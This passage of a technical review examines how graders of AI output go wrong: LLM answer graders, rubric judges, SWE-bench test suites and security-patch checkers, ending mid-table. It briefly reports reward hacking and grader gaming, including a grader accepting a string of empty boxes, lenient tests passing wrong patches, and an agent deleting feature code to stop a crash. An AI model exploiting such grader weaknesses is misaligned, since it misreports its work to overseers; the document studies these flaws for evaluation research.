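Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Cai and colleagues as evidence that language-model graders lean towards accepting answers. They give a false-negative figure of 16.2% and a false-positive figure of 33.6% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. According to Cai and colleagues' appendix, the grader wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, and both percentages are shares of all 500 answers. The FRR and FAR are higher, because they divide by only the correct and only the incorrect answers, respectively.

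The real rates must be higher. Of the 500 answers, 168 were wrong but accepted, so at most 332 were correct and the FRR is at least 81/332, or 24%. Likewise, the FAR is at least 168/419, or 40%. If half of the answers were correct, the FRR would be 32% and the FAR 67%.

This grader does not look useful under any possible split between correct and wrong answers. Under the most favourable split, with about 205 correct answers, it accepted 60% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two.

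This result probably has little bearing on graders that have an answer key, because Cai and colleagues describe the grader's input as the problem and the model's solution and do not mention a key. Their rule-based checker, which did have a key, wrongly rejected 52 of the 500 answers and wrongly accepted none. Language-model graders can also be led to accept empty or manipulated answers. The one in this study accepted a string of empty boxes when the correct answer was −50.

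### Why false rejections gather on hard problems

Zhou and colleagues studied graders without an answer key in much more detail. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to solve problems and to grade solutions. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate across all 15 models to divide the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Each grader then judged a sample of correct and wrong solutions.

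The graders recognised correct solutions less often as the problems became harder. Gupta and Joshi report that the graders rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Difficulty had no such consistent effect on how often the graders caught wrong solutions.

A likely reason is that a grader without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares the results. If it makes a mistake, a correct solution looks wrong. In the extreme case, where a grader rejects every answer that differs from its own, its false rejection rate is roughly the share of problems it gets wrong. When graders rejected correct responses, Zhou and colleagues checked the graders' written reasoning for mistakes in solving the problem.

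Some answers are easy to check without solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factorisation, where multiplying two proposed factors of a large number is far easier than finding them. A proposed root can also be put back into its equation. But there is often no such shortcut for checking a count of the ways to arrange some objects. The steep rise in false rejections suggests that many of the hard problems in the study were also hard to check without solving them.

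The study's definition of difficulty also contributes to the effect. The same 15 models determined which problems were hard and then acted as graders, so the hardest quarter contains the problems these graders were least able to solve. A more capable model would find some of them easy. The 49.0% therefore depends on how hard the problems were for these graders, and would not apply to every grader.

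#### What this means for stronger models

Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger grader helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where grading improved in line with the grader's ability to solve problems. Weaker graders did about as well as stronger ones on easy problems, and on hard problems extra ability made little difference until the grader passed a certain level. Reasoning models showed the same pattern of false rejections, although longer reasoning helped somewhat.

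A stronger policy can make an unchanged grader less accurate, because more of the policy's correct answers are to hard problems. Suppose 90% of a policy's correct answers are to problems like those in the easiest quarter and 10% are to problems like those in the hardest quarter. At the rates above, the grader rejects about 5% of the correct answers. If the policy improves until the hard problems make up 30% of its correct answers, the grader rejects about 15%.

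That calculation assumes that the error rate at each level of difficulty doesn't depend on which model wrote the solution. Zhou and colleagues found that graders recognised stronger models' correct solutions slightly more often, which would offset part of the increase. They also found a much larger change in how often graders accepted wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong solutions one grader caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. A grader without an answer key can therefore reject a strong policy's correct solutions to the hardest problems and also accept its more convincing wrong solutions.

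The ground truth in this study is also imperfect. Zhou and colleagues used Math-Verify to decide which responses were correct, with a language model as a second grader to reduce false negatives. Both graders had the answer key, so their errors are less likely to depend on whether they could solve the problem, but some responses labelled wrong may still have been correct.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

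A grader with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself, and Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *VerifyBench* that having one is important for grading. Their benchmark tests graders that compare a response with a reference answer, which can be a number, an expression, a multiple-choice option or a piece of text. Grading can still be hard with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on the benchmark's harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, compared with about 8 for the best systems.

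Li and colleagues (2025) published a different benchmark under the same name. It has about 1,000 questions in each of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with long responses to grade. Some correct responses are worded very differently from the reference, while some wrong ones contain only a subtle mistake. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, specialised graders, which are trained to judge equivalence, were more accurate than general models but still missed valid variants.

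Accuracy is a poor way to compare graders on false rejection because it combines false rejections with false acceptances. In Tao and colleagues' table, Ma and colleagues' grader has an accuracy of 70.9% and the reward model with a threshold of 7 has 71.9%, but the first rejects half of all correct answers and the second just over a third. Someone choosing a grader for training needs both error rates, preferably measured on answers from the policy that will be trained.

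### Grading with a rubric

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so designers write a rubric, a list of things that a good response should do. A language model, often called a judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual one:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

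Criteria that describe something to avoid have negative weights, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for mentioning a heart attack and 2 for asking about medication, and subtract 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that does everything right earns 10 out of 10 points, for a reward of 1. If the judge overlooks the advice about emergency care, the reward falls to 0.5.

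False rejection is therefore a matter of degree here, and how much each mistake matters depends on the criterion's weight. When a criterion carries a penalty, wrongly marking it as met lowers the reward instead of raising it. For example, if the judge wrongly decides that the response recommended an unsafe dose, the response loses 0.4 of its reward.

Adding up weights also lets a response offset a missing essential point by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. This prevents the offsetting but can increase false rejections. If a judge misses 5% of the criteria that a response has met, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly deny credit about 14% of the time when a response meets all the criteria in a group of three.

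Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weaker judge's verdicts with those of a panel of frontier models. Gupta and Joshi put the weaker judge's false negatives at 6.8% and its false positives at 10.3% for the medical rubrics, and at 4.4% and 19.8% for the science rubrics. They don't give the denominators, so these could be shares of all verdicts, as in Cai and colleagues' test. Researchers appear to give more attention to wrongly credited criteria than to wrongly rejected ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, tracks the fraction of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, but has no separate measure for the reverse.

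Even a perfectly accurate judge can undervalue a good response if the rubric is incomplete, because sensible advice gets no points when no criterion covers it. To test how much the rubric matters, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then had frontier models compare its responses with the original model's. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%.

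If both figures cover the same prompts, the two methods reached opposite conclusions on at least 64% of them. The judges without a rubric are also language models, so their preferences may be wrong. But if they were right, the rubric ranked the better response lower on most prompts, and a more accurate judge would not have helped because it would have applied the same incomplete rubric.

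## Software tests that reject working code

An automated grader can run a program on test inputs and check the results, so two solutions that look nothing alike can both pass. This avoids most of the notation problems that affect answer checkers, but a test can still require something that a correct program has no reason to do.

### How graders mark a coding task

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, and its successors. SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task began as an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project. The pull request contains the fix, known as the reference patch, and tests for it.

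An AI agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, then writes its own patch without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that the grader runs on the patch. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch, so they should show whether the agent's patch fixes the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the reference patch, and they catch damage to the rest of the project. The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both sets, so a single unreasonable test can reject a correct patch.

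### Why tests can only sample behaviour

An ideal grader might accept every patch that gives the program the same behavior as the reference patch, but no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether any given program ever finishes. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether any two given programs are equivalent. For any program P, a second program can be written that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints 1 if P has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. This second program behaves the same as one that always prints 0 exactly when P never finishes, so an algorithm that could decide equivalence could also decide whether P finishes.

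Software can prove equivalence for some pairs of programs, but graders of large projects rely on tests, which try a limited number of inputs. Different results on one input show that two programs are not equivalent, but programs that agree on every input tried may still differ on another. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared patches with the reference by calling the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and acknowledges that this cannot prove two patches equivalent.

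Matching the reference exactly would often be the wrong standard, because an issue rarely settles every detail. Rajan compared the behaviour of 873 patches from a coding model's training data with that of the reference solutions. All the patches had passed their tests, but 169 gave a different result from the reference on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged that 60 were wrong fixes, 91 differed harmlessly and 18 were unclear. The harmless differences included the order of results and their formatting, and in 15 cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A grader that required the reference's behaviour would have rejected all 169. The split is approximate, since no person checked it and a second model judged 32 more of the patches wrong.

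### Tests written for one pull request

Developers write tests for a pull request to confirm that one particular fix works, and they have little reason to consider other ways to fix the problem. Their tests can therefore require the names, messages and return values they happened to choose.

OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` argument. An obvious fix is to make the argument work, but the project's developers decided to phase it out. The test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording they agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. An agent that makes the argument work will fail, and so will one that phases it out with a differently worded warning.

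To remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of its tasks, with three developers rating each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's concern was enough to flag a task, and it acknowledges that this probably removed too many. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

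Unfair tests remained even after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives three examples that show different aspects of the problem.

Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool that draws diagrams of it. The issue in pylint-4551 is a request for those diagrams to include the code's type annotations. The reference patch adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. If a patch has no function with that name, the import fails before any of the file's tests run, and the grader rejects the patch without checking its diagrams.

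The task **sympy-18199** comes from a pull request to SymPy, a library for algebra. The pull request fixed three issues with a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The task describes only one of them, that the function misses the root x = 0 when p divides a, but the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

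The tests for django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it anyway. Its written reasoning refers to Django introducing such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2, so it was drawing on the real project's history. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

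OpenAI calls tests like pylint's "narrow" because they enforce one way of writing the solution, and tests like SymPy's "wide" because they check for functions that the task didn't describe. The Django case shows that a test can be unfair even if some model passes it. A model that remembers the original fix can pass, while an equally skilled model that hasn't seen it can write a working patch and fail.

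### How much of SWE-bench Verified is affected

The examples come from an audit OpenAI published in February 2026. It covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of tasks and shares of the whole benchmark.

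| Problem | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. If the engineers were right, the tasks they found to have a serious problem make up about 16% of the full set, and some of the 362 tasks they didn't review may have one too. A task that o3 solves reliably can still have narrow tests if o3 happens to make the same choices as the original developer.

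OpenAI claims in its opening summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. In the main text, however, it describes the 59.4% as tasks with problems in the tests, the task description or both, which make them extremely difficult or impossible. The seven tasks in the "other" row may not involve unfair tests. Without them, the share is 54.3% of the audited tasks, or 15% of the benchmark.

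#### A check of all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined every task, including those that agents usually solve. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every correct fix would pass if written by competent developers who had read the description but had not seen the tests or the original fix. They flagged a task if both models answered that some correct fixes would fail.

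The method flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate set of tasks with known answers, it flagged 89% of those with unfair tests and 4% of those without. Correcting for these error rates would barely change the 23%, but the tasks with known answers were mostly clear cases, and the method may do worse on borderline ones. Flags were far more common among hard tasks, covering 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions solved but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

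Aggarwal and Hu looked for correct fixes that the tests had rejected, since a model's opinion that a correct fix would fail doesn't show that one exists. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks but broken no regression tests, all from the top 30 submissions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions left open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. The loosened tests accepted 1,331 of the patches (61%).

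In one of these tasks, the issue is a request for pylint to stop storing data in a particular folder and follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The original tests pass only if pylint uses the system's cache folder. None of the patches from the top 30 submissions passed those tests, but all 30 passed the loosened version.

Loosening a fair test also lets more patches through, and some of those will be wrong. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each, and in four of the tasks those patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 1,331 patches probably have similar gaps, so 61% is an upper bound on the share that the original tests wrongly rejected.

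These results allow a rough estimate of FRR, which is a share of correct patches rather than tasks. The 30 submissions solved tasks 11,162 times under the original tests. If all those patches and the 1,331 rejected ones were correct, the tests rejected 1,331 of 12,493 correct patches, or about 11%. If only half of the 1,331 were correct, the FRR would be about 6%. Both estimates leave out correct patches that failed on other tasks. They also count every accepted patch as correct, and the true FRR would be higher if some were wrong.

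The errors are concentrated in the 117 flagged tasks, where the same calculation gives an FRR of up to 55%. Many agents may therefore lose credit on the same tasks, and running an agent again won't help if it keeps choosing a design that the tests reject.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its designers had tried to prevent unfair tests by adding a list of requirements to each task, along with the names and inputs of any new functions.

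OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

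Not every "broken" task rejects correct work. Some have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' review did so for 4.1%. Subtracting these tasks leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, so the two reviews found similar numbers of tasks with the other problems, which are strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The subtraction is rough because some tasks had several problems. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

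For this audit, OpenAI also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second new name places the fault in the task description. Either name for wide tests fits, since the problem can be fixed by removing the test or stating the requirement it checks. Sometimes the description and the test contradict each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an OpenLibrary task whose description asks for one space while the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the description will fail.

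#### Repairing the instructions

Scale AI and Reflection AI have since revised the benchmark, repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks (66%), according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). That figure includes many technical changes to the grading programs. For 141 tasks, the main problem was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never stated, and for another 15 the instructions contradicted the tests. These 156 tasks are 21% of the benchmark, close to the results of OpenAI's two reviews. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 35%, but the researchers had no set of fair SWE-bench Pro tasks to measure false alarms on.

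One of the unstated requirements was in a task from vuls, a security scanner. The agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the name of an application's folder if it couldn't read the proper name. For a folder called `Sample.app`, agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ending. No configuration had solved the task. After Dan and colleagues added to the instructions that the name should appear without `.app`, all five systems they compared passed.

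When a test required something the instructions omitted, they added the requirement to the instructions. They never loosened the test to fit the instructions, because they held that doing so would change what the benchmark measures. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then wrote a solution from the revised instructions, and they kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

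When a test requires a file name or exact value that the instructions omit, adding it to the instructions is a good repair. This works less well when a test checks the reference patch's internal workings, because stating the requirement would give away the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded 22 tasks with unstated requirements. Loosening the tests, as Aggarwal and Hu did, could save some tasks like these, but it risks accepting wrong patches. Their loosened pylint test, for example, would accept `/tmp/pylint` as a storage folder, which the issue gives no reason to use.

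### Failures in the grading setup

A grader can also reject a correct patch for reasons unrelated to what its tests require. In a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, every correct patch had to update a certain configuration file. The hidden tests came with their own changes to the same file. The grader couldn't apply these changes on top of the agent's version, so it failed the patch. Dan and colleagues counted 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 that failed this way across the benchmark. Their revised grader first restores the files that the hidden tests will change, and none of those runs fail under it.

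In sixteen of the discarded tasks, the list of required tests included a whole file, so an unrelated or unreliable test in that file could reject a correct patch. In a task from teleport, a tool for secure access to servers, the grader skipped a test because a piece of security software was missing, then counted the skipped test as a failure. On other tasks, the test runner started up to 128 processes for a small test file and crashed with the message "no tests ran".

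Dan and colleagues list 247 of the 480 changed tasks under the grading setup. Most of these changes limited the grader to the relevant tests or corrected how it read their results, so the figure is not a count of tasks that rejected correct patches. Errors in the grading setup are still worth looking for first, because fixing them doesn't require anyone to decide what the issue meant.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

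Other researchers have studied the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong code. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks. They ran the new tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed, and two of the researchers examined by hand any case where the results differed. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. After also correcting errors in how the grader read its test logs, they found 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had accepted.

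One task, from the plotting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only an x value was missing.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later used a more aggressive method and reported a much larger problem. It strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%). In SWE-bench Pro, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 still accepted a patch that failed an additional test that the reference patch passed.

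These findings are consistent with the audits of strict tests. A test suite can require the exact wording of a warning and also include no case where a row has one missing value. A benchmark can therefore reject many correct patches and accept many wrong ones, sometimes on the same task.

### How additional tests cause false rejections

The usual remedy for lenient tests is to add more tests, which can lower FAR but can also raise FRR. A patch must pass every test, so an additional test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse.

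The main example in *SWE-ABS* shows how hard it can be to tell a better test from an unfair one. It involves a Django issue about changing how the program passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches did not. Those patches passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed a new one that used other types of values, such as whole numbers. Yu, Cao and colleagues count them as wrong because `subprocess.run`, the Python function that receives the password, accepts it only as text. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a developer could reasonably assume that a password is already text. The new test might be unfair under Aggarwal and Hu's definition.

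*SWE-ABS* includes safeguards against false rejections. A language model looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference patch and makes them more general. The system also generates variations of the reference patch, and three models vote on whether each is equivalent to it. If the new tests reject a variation that the models consider equivalent, another model loosens them. This should remove some unfair tests, though it relies on models to judge equivalence and on the variations to resemble the fixes that agents write.

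#### Checking new tests on the reference patch

The simplest safeguard is to run each new test on the reference patch, which is known to be acceptable. Rajan found that model-written tests often fail even this check. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests intended to block wrong patches on 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Six of the tests crashed or didn't run. Of the remaining 105 tests, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Rajan examined six such failures from an earlier run and found that each came from a plain mistake, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that expected the opposite of the documented behaviour.

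The sample is small and Sonnet 4 is an old model, so the 61.9% may not apply to newer models. The figure is also a share of tests, not of correct patches. But any one of those 65 tests would have rejected the developers' own fix if its task had used it.

Passing the check shows only that a test accepts one correct patch. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 tasks, then had coding agents write a set of tests for each task from scratch and measured which patches those tests accepted. The table shows three of the results, averaged over tasks.

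| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at catching wrong patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. They gave the correct result for the original code, the reference patch and every other patch on 9.2% of the tasks, the highest share of any model.

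One of its test suites was for Caddy, a web server. In the reported issue, Caddy won't start if a user lists several network addresses in a setting called `default_bind`. The suite failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch, as it should. But it also checked for an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. It accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches for that task, a problem that running the tests on the reference patch would not have revealed.

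Lu and colleagues call a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so any errors in those tests affect their results. They reduced this risk by removing tasks whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation. They also withhold credit when a test run gives no clear result, so some of the correct patches that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed to accept received no verdict rather than a rejection. However, any official tests that remained too narrow would have excluded unusual but correct patches from the "correct" group. New tests may be especially likely to reject such patches, and the study could not count those rejections.

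## Grading security fixes

A security fix has to remove a flaw and leave the program's legitimate behaviour unchanged. *SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 79 papers on automated vulnerability repair, divides the second requirement into introducing no new bugs and preserving the original functionality.

It is usually easier to check that a flaw no longer shows than to check that the program still behaves as it should. Many of the flaws in this research are memory errors in C and C++ programs. They crash the program or set off a sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program for invalid memory accesses. Nothing comparable signals correct behavior, so the grader needs a standard to compare the program with.

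Graders can falsely reject many security fixes when they require the same behaviour as the reference patch. Suppose a program crashes on an image file with an impossible width. One fix returns a general error code, another returns a specific code with a message, and a third ignores the bad value and shows as much of the image as it can. All three may be safe, and the bug report may not specify which behaviour is right. If the reference patch does one of these, a grader that requires the same behaviour on that file accepts that fix and rejects the other two.

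### Matching text, replaying the crash and running tests

The strictest check requires a patch to match the text of the reference patch exactly. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the image library OpenEXR. OpenAI's coding agent Codex added the same safety check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. It also added a comment, worded the error message differently and changed a loop bound. An exact text comparison would reject the patch even if the error message were the only difference.

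A looser comparison can still reject correct fixes. Shen and colleagues built a similarity score that ignores comments and the wording of messages. They used it to detect memorised patches, not to grade them. None of Codex's patches on their benchmark scored above their threshold for close similarity, yet Codex solved 59.2% of the tasks under their behavioural checks. A grader with that threshold would have rejected all of those solutions. The tasks were designed to defeat memorisation, which probably widened the gap. On an older benchmark of publicly known flaws, 22% of Codex's patches scored above the threshold.

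A grader that compares a patch's text with a reference fix accepts few wrong patches unless the reference is wrong. One dataset lists a change to the graphics library Skia as the fix for a memory error, but the change only altered how the test program reads its input. A grader using that reference would accept a patch that leaves the error in place and reject a real fix.

Replay is far more lenient. The grader runs the patched program on the input that caused the crash and accepts the patch if no memory error occurs. Since the program may refuse the input or process it safely, replay should almost never reject a correct fix. But it also accepts a patch that removes the feature containing the flaw. In nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, an agent stopped a crash by deleting the code that extracts metadata from encrypted connections. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), another survey,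 uses the standard term "plausible" for a patch that has passed security validation but may not fix the flaw.

Many graders therefore replay several failing inputs found by fuzzing, which means running the program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. This exposes more incomplete fixes but can cause false rejections, because a generated input may trigger a different bug that the patch was not meant to fix.

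The developers' tests check only the legitimate behaviour that someone thought to test. They can reject a correct security fix over a name or a message, as they do with ordinary bug fixes, and they can also miss serious damage. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a patch that stops a crash in the smart-card software OpenSC and passes the project's tests. But the patch also reverses a condition, so the program refuses every valid name.

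### Comparing the patch with a repaired program

PatchBench, released in September 2026, adds a comparison with a correctly repaired version of the program. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, starting from the developers' fix and removing changes unrelated to the flaw. They discarded tasks where the developers' fix missed the root cause.

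The grader then works as follows:

1. Fuzzers generate inputs in two ten-minute runs.
2. The grader runs these inputs on the vulnerable program and on the reference-patched program. Inputs that cause the memory error only in the vulnerable program form the crashing set. Inputs that cause no memory error in either program form the benign set.
3. It runs the agent's patched program on the crashing set and rejects the patch if any memory error occurs.
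4. It runs the patched program on the benign set and rejects the patch if a memory error occurs or if the output differs from that of the reference-patched program.
5. It runs the project's unit tests and rejects the patch if it fails any test that the reference-patched program passes.

Step 2 prevents false rejections caused by unrelated bugs, because an input that still crashes the reference-patched program is left out of both sets. Step 3 doesn't check the output, so all three fixes for the image file would pass it. Step 4 compares only final results, such as decoded values or the contents of generated files. Meta's AutoPatchBench compares the program's state inside functions. Shen and colleagues object that this may reject good patches, since two programs can reach the same result through different intermediate states. They also run the reference-patched program three times and discard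 inputs whose output varies.

Some harmless differences can still cause a rejection. Shen and colleagues state the output rule for inputs that the reference-patched program accepts, but the benign set contains any input that causes no memory error in either program. Fuzzers produce many malformed inputs, and some of these will, by chance, cause no memory error in the vulnerable program. If the reference patch refuses such an input and the agent's patch handles it safely, the outputs may differ and the agent's patch would fail.

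The table shows results for four of the 11 agents in the study, along with the average for all 11.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Passes step 3 | Passes steps 4 and 5 | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
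| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Grading fixes by replaying the original crash gives an average score 1.83 times as high as grading them with the full set of checks. It also puts GPT-5 well ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini 3.5 Flash solved slightly more tasks.

These gaps could come from false rejections as well as from bad patches, so Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison. None of them fixed the flaw. This is good evidence for the output comparison, but it covers only 18 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash and failed a later check. The researchers sorted failures like these by type but did not report how many of the other 63 were false rejections.

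Nine of the 126 accepted Codex patches (about 7%) were false acceptances that left the root cause partly unfixed in ways the generated inputs didn't reveal.

### Comparing the patch with the vulnerable program

A newly discovered flaw has no reference patch. DeepDiff, published in October 2026, uses the vulnerable program as the standard, on the principle that a patch should change the program's behavior only on inputs that crash it.

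In its main form, DeepDiff has a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) read both versions of the code and propose inputs on which they might behave differently. It discards any inputs that crash the vulnerable program and runs both versions on the rest. It then compares the values that each version writes to variables in the affected function, ignoring the order of the writes and, as far as it can, differences in memory addresses. If any other difference remains, DeepDiff flags the patch.

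Sarker and Lahiri tested several versions of the method on 134 correct patches and 251 wrong ones. The correct patches are the developers' fixes and a few equivalents. The wrong ones are developers' fixes with small deliberate mistakes, such as a reversed condition or a limit that is off by one. The table treats each flag as a rejection. (The "recall" that Sarker and Lahiri report is the share of wrong patches they catch, which is one minus FAR.)

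| How the method looks for differences | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs altered copies of the crashing input | 6% | 90% |
| Runs inputs that a model writes from the code and crash report | 16% | 54% |
| Runs inputs that a model proposes for this patch | 18% | 36% |
| Same, but requires evidence of a visible effect | 13% | 38% |
| Also runs inputs proposed for other patches | 30% | 29% |
| A model reads the code and nothing is run | 19% | 21% |
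| Same, but requires at least 12 proposed inputs | 0% | 84% |

Running more inputs catches more wrong patches but also rejects more correct ones. Requiring evidence of a visible effect is a better tradeoff, since it lowers the false rejection rate by five percentage points and raises the false acceptance rate by only two. The grader version that only reads the code does surprisingly well, but small deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot by reading than the mistakes agents make.

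Sarker and Lahiri attribute 29% of the false alarms to limitations of the comparison, such as difficulty handling renamed variables. Others occur when developers change the program's behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC flaw, the program crashed when a function returned zero, but carried on when the function returned a negative number to signal an error. The developers' fix stops the crash and also makes the program return the error. DeepDiff flags the fix because the program now behaves differently on inputs that never crashed it.

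PatchBench's rule could give the opposite verdicts here. If a patch stopped the crash but let the program continue after an error, its behavior would match the vulnerable program's, so DeepDiff would accept it. PatchBench would reject the same patch for differing from the developers' fix if the benign set included an input that caused the error. Whether a rejection by either grader is false depends on whether handling the error was part of the task.

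Sarker and Lahiri intend a flag as a request for review, and DeepDiff supplies the input that revealed the difference so a developer can decide whether it matters. An FRR of 18% may be tolerable for that purpose, but it is much worse for a benchmark or training run that scores every flagged patch zero. The true rate for agents' patches could also be higher, because the study counts a patch as correct only if it is equivalent to the developers' fix, which excludes correct fixes with a different design.

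### An audit of 51 plausible patches

Reviewers can recognise such fixes by reading them. Li, Shezan and colleagues found that 56 of the 79 papers they examined used manual checking, alone or with other methods. The audit in *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the standard reviewers apply.

The CodeMechanic system writes temporary protections against memory errors. It works out which part of memory the program is allowed to use, then inserts a check just before the dangerous access. The check stops the program if the access would fall outside the permitted range. On 101 real bugs, CodeMechanic produced 51 patches that passed replay. Zheng and colleagues compared each patch with the developers' repair.

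| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' repair | 6 |
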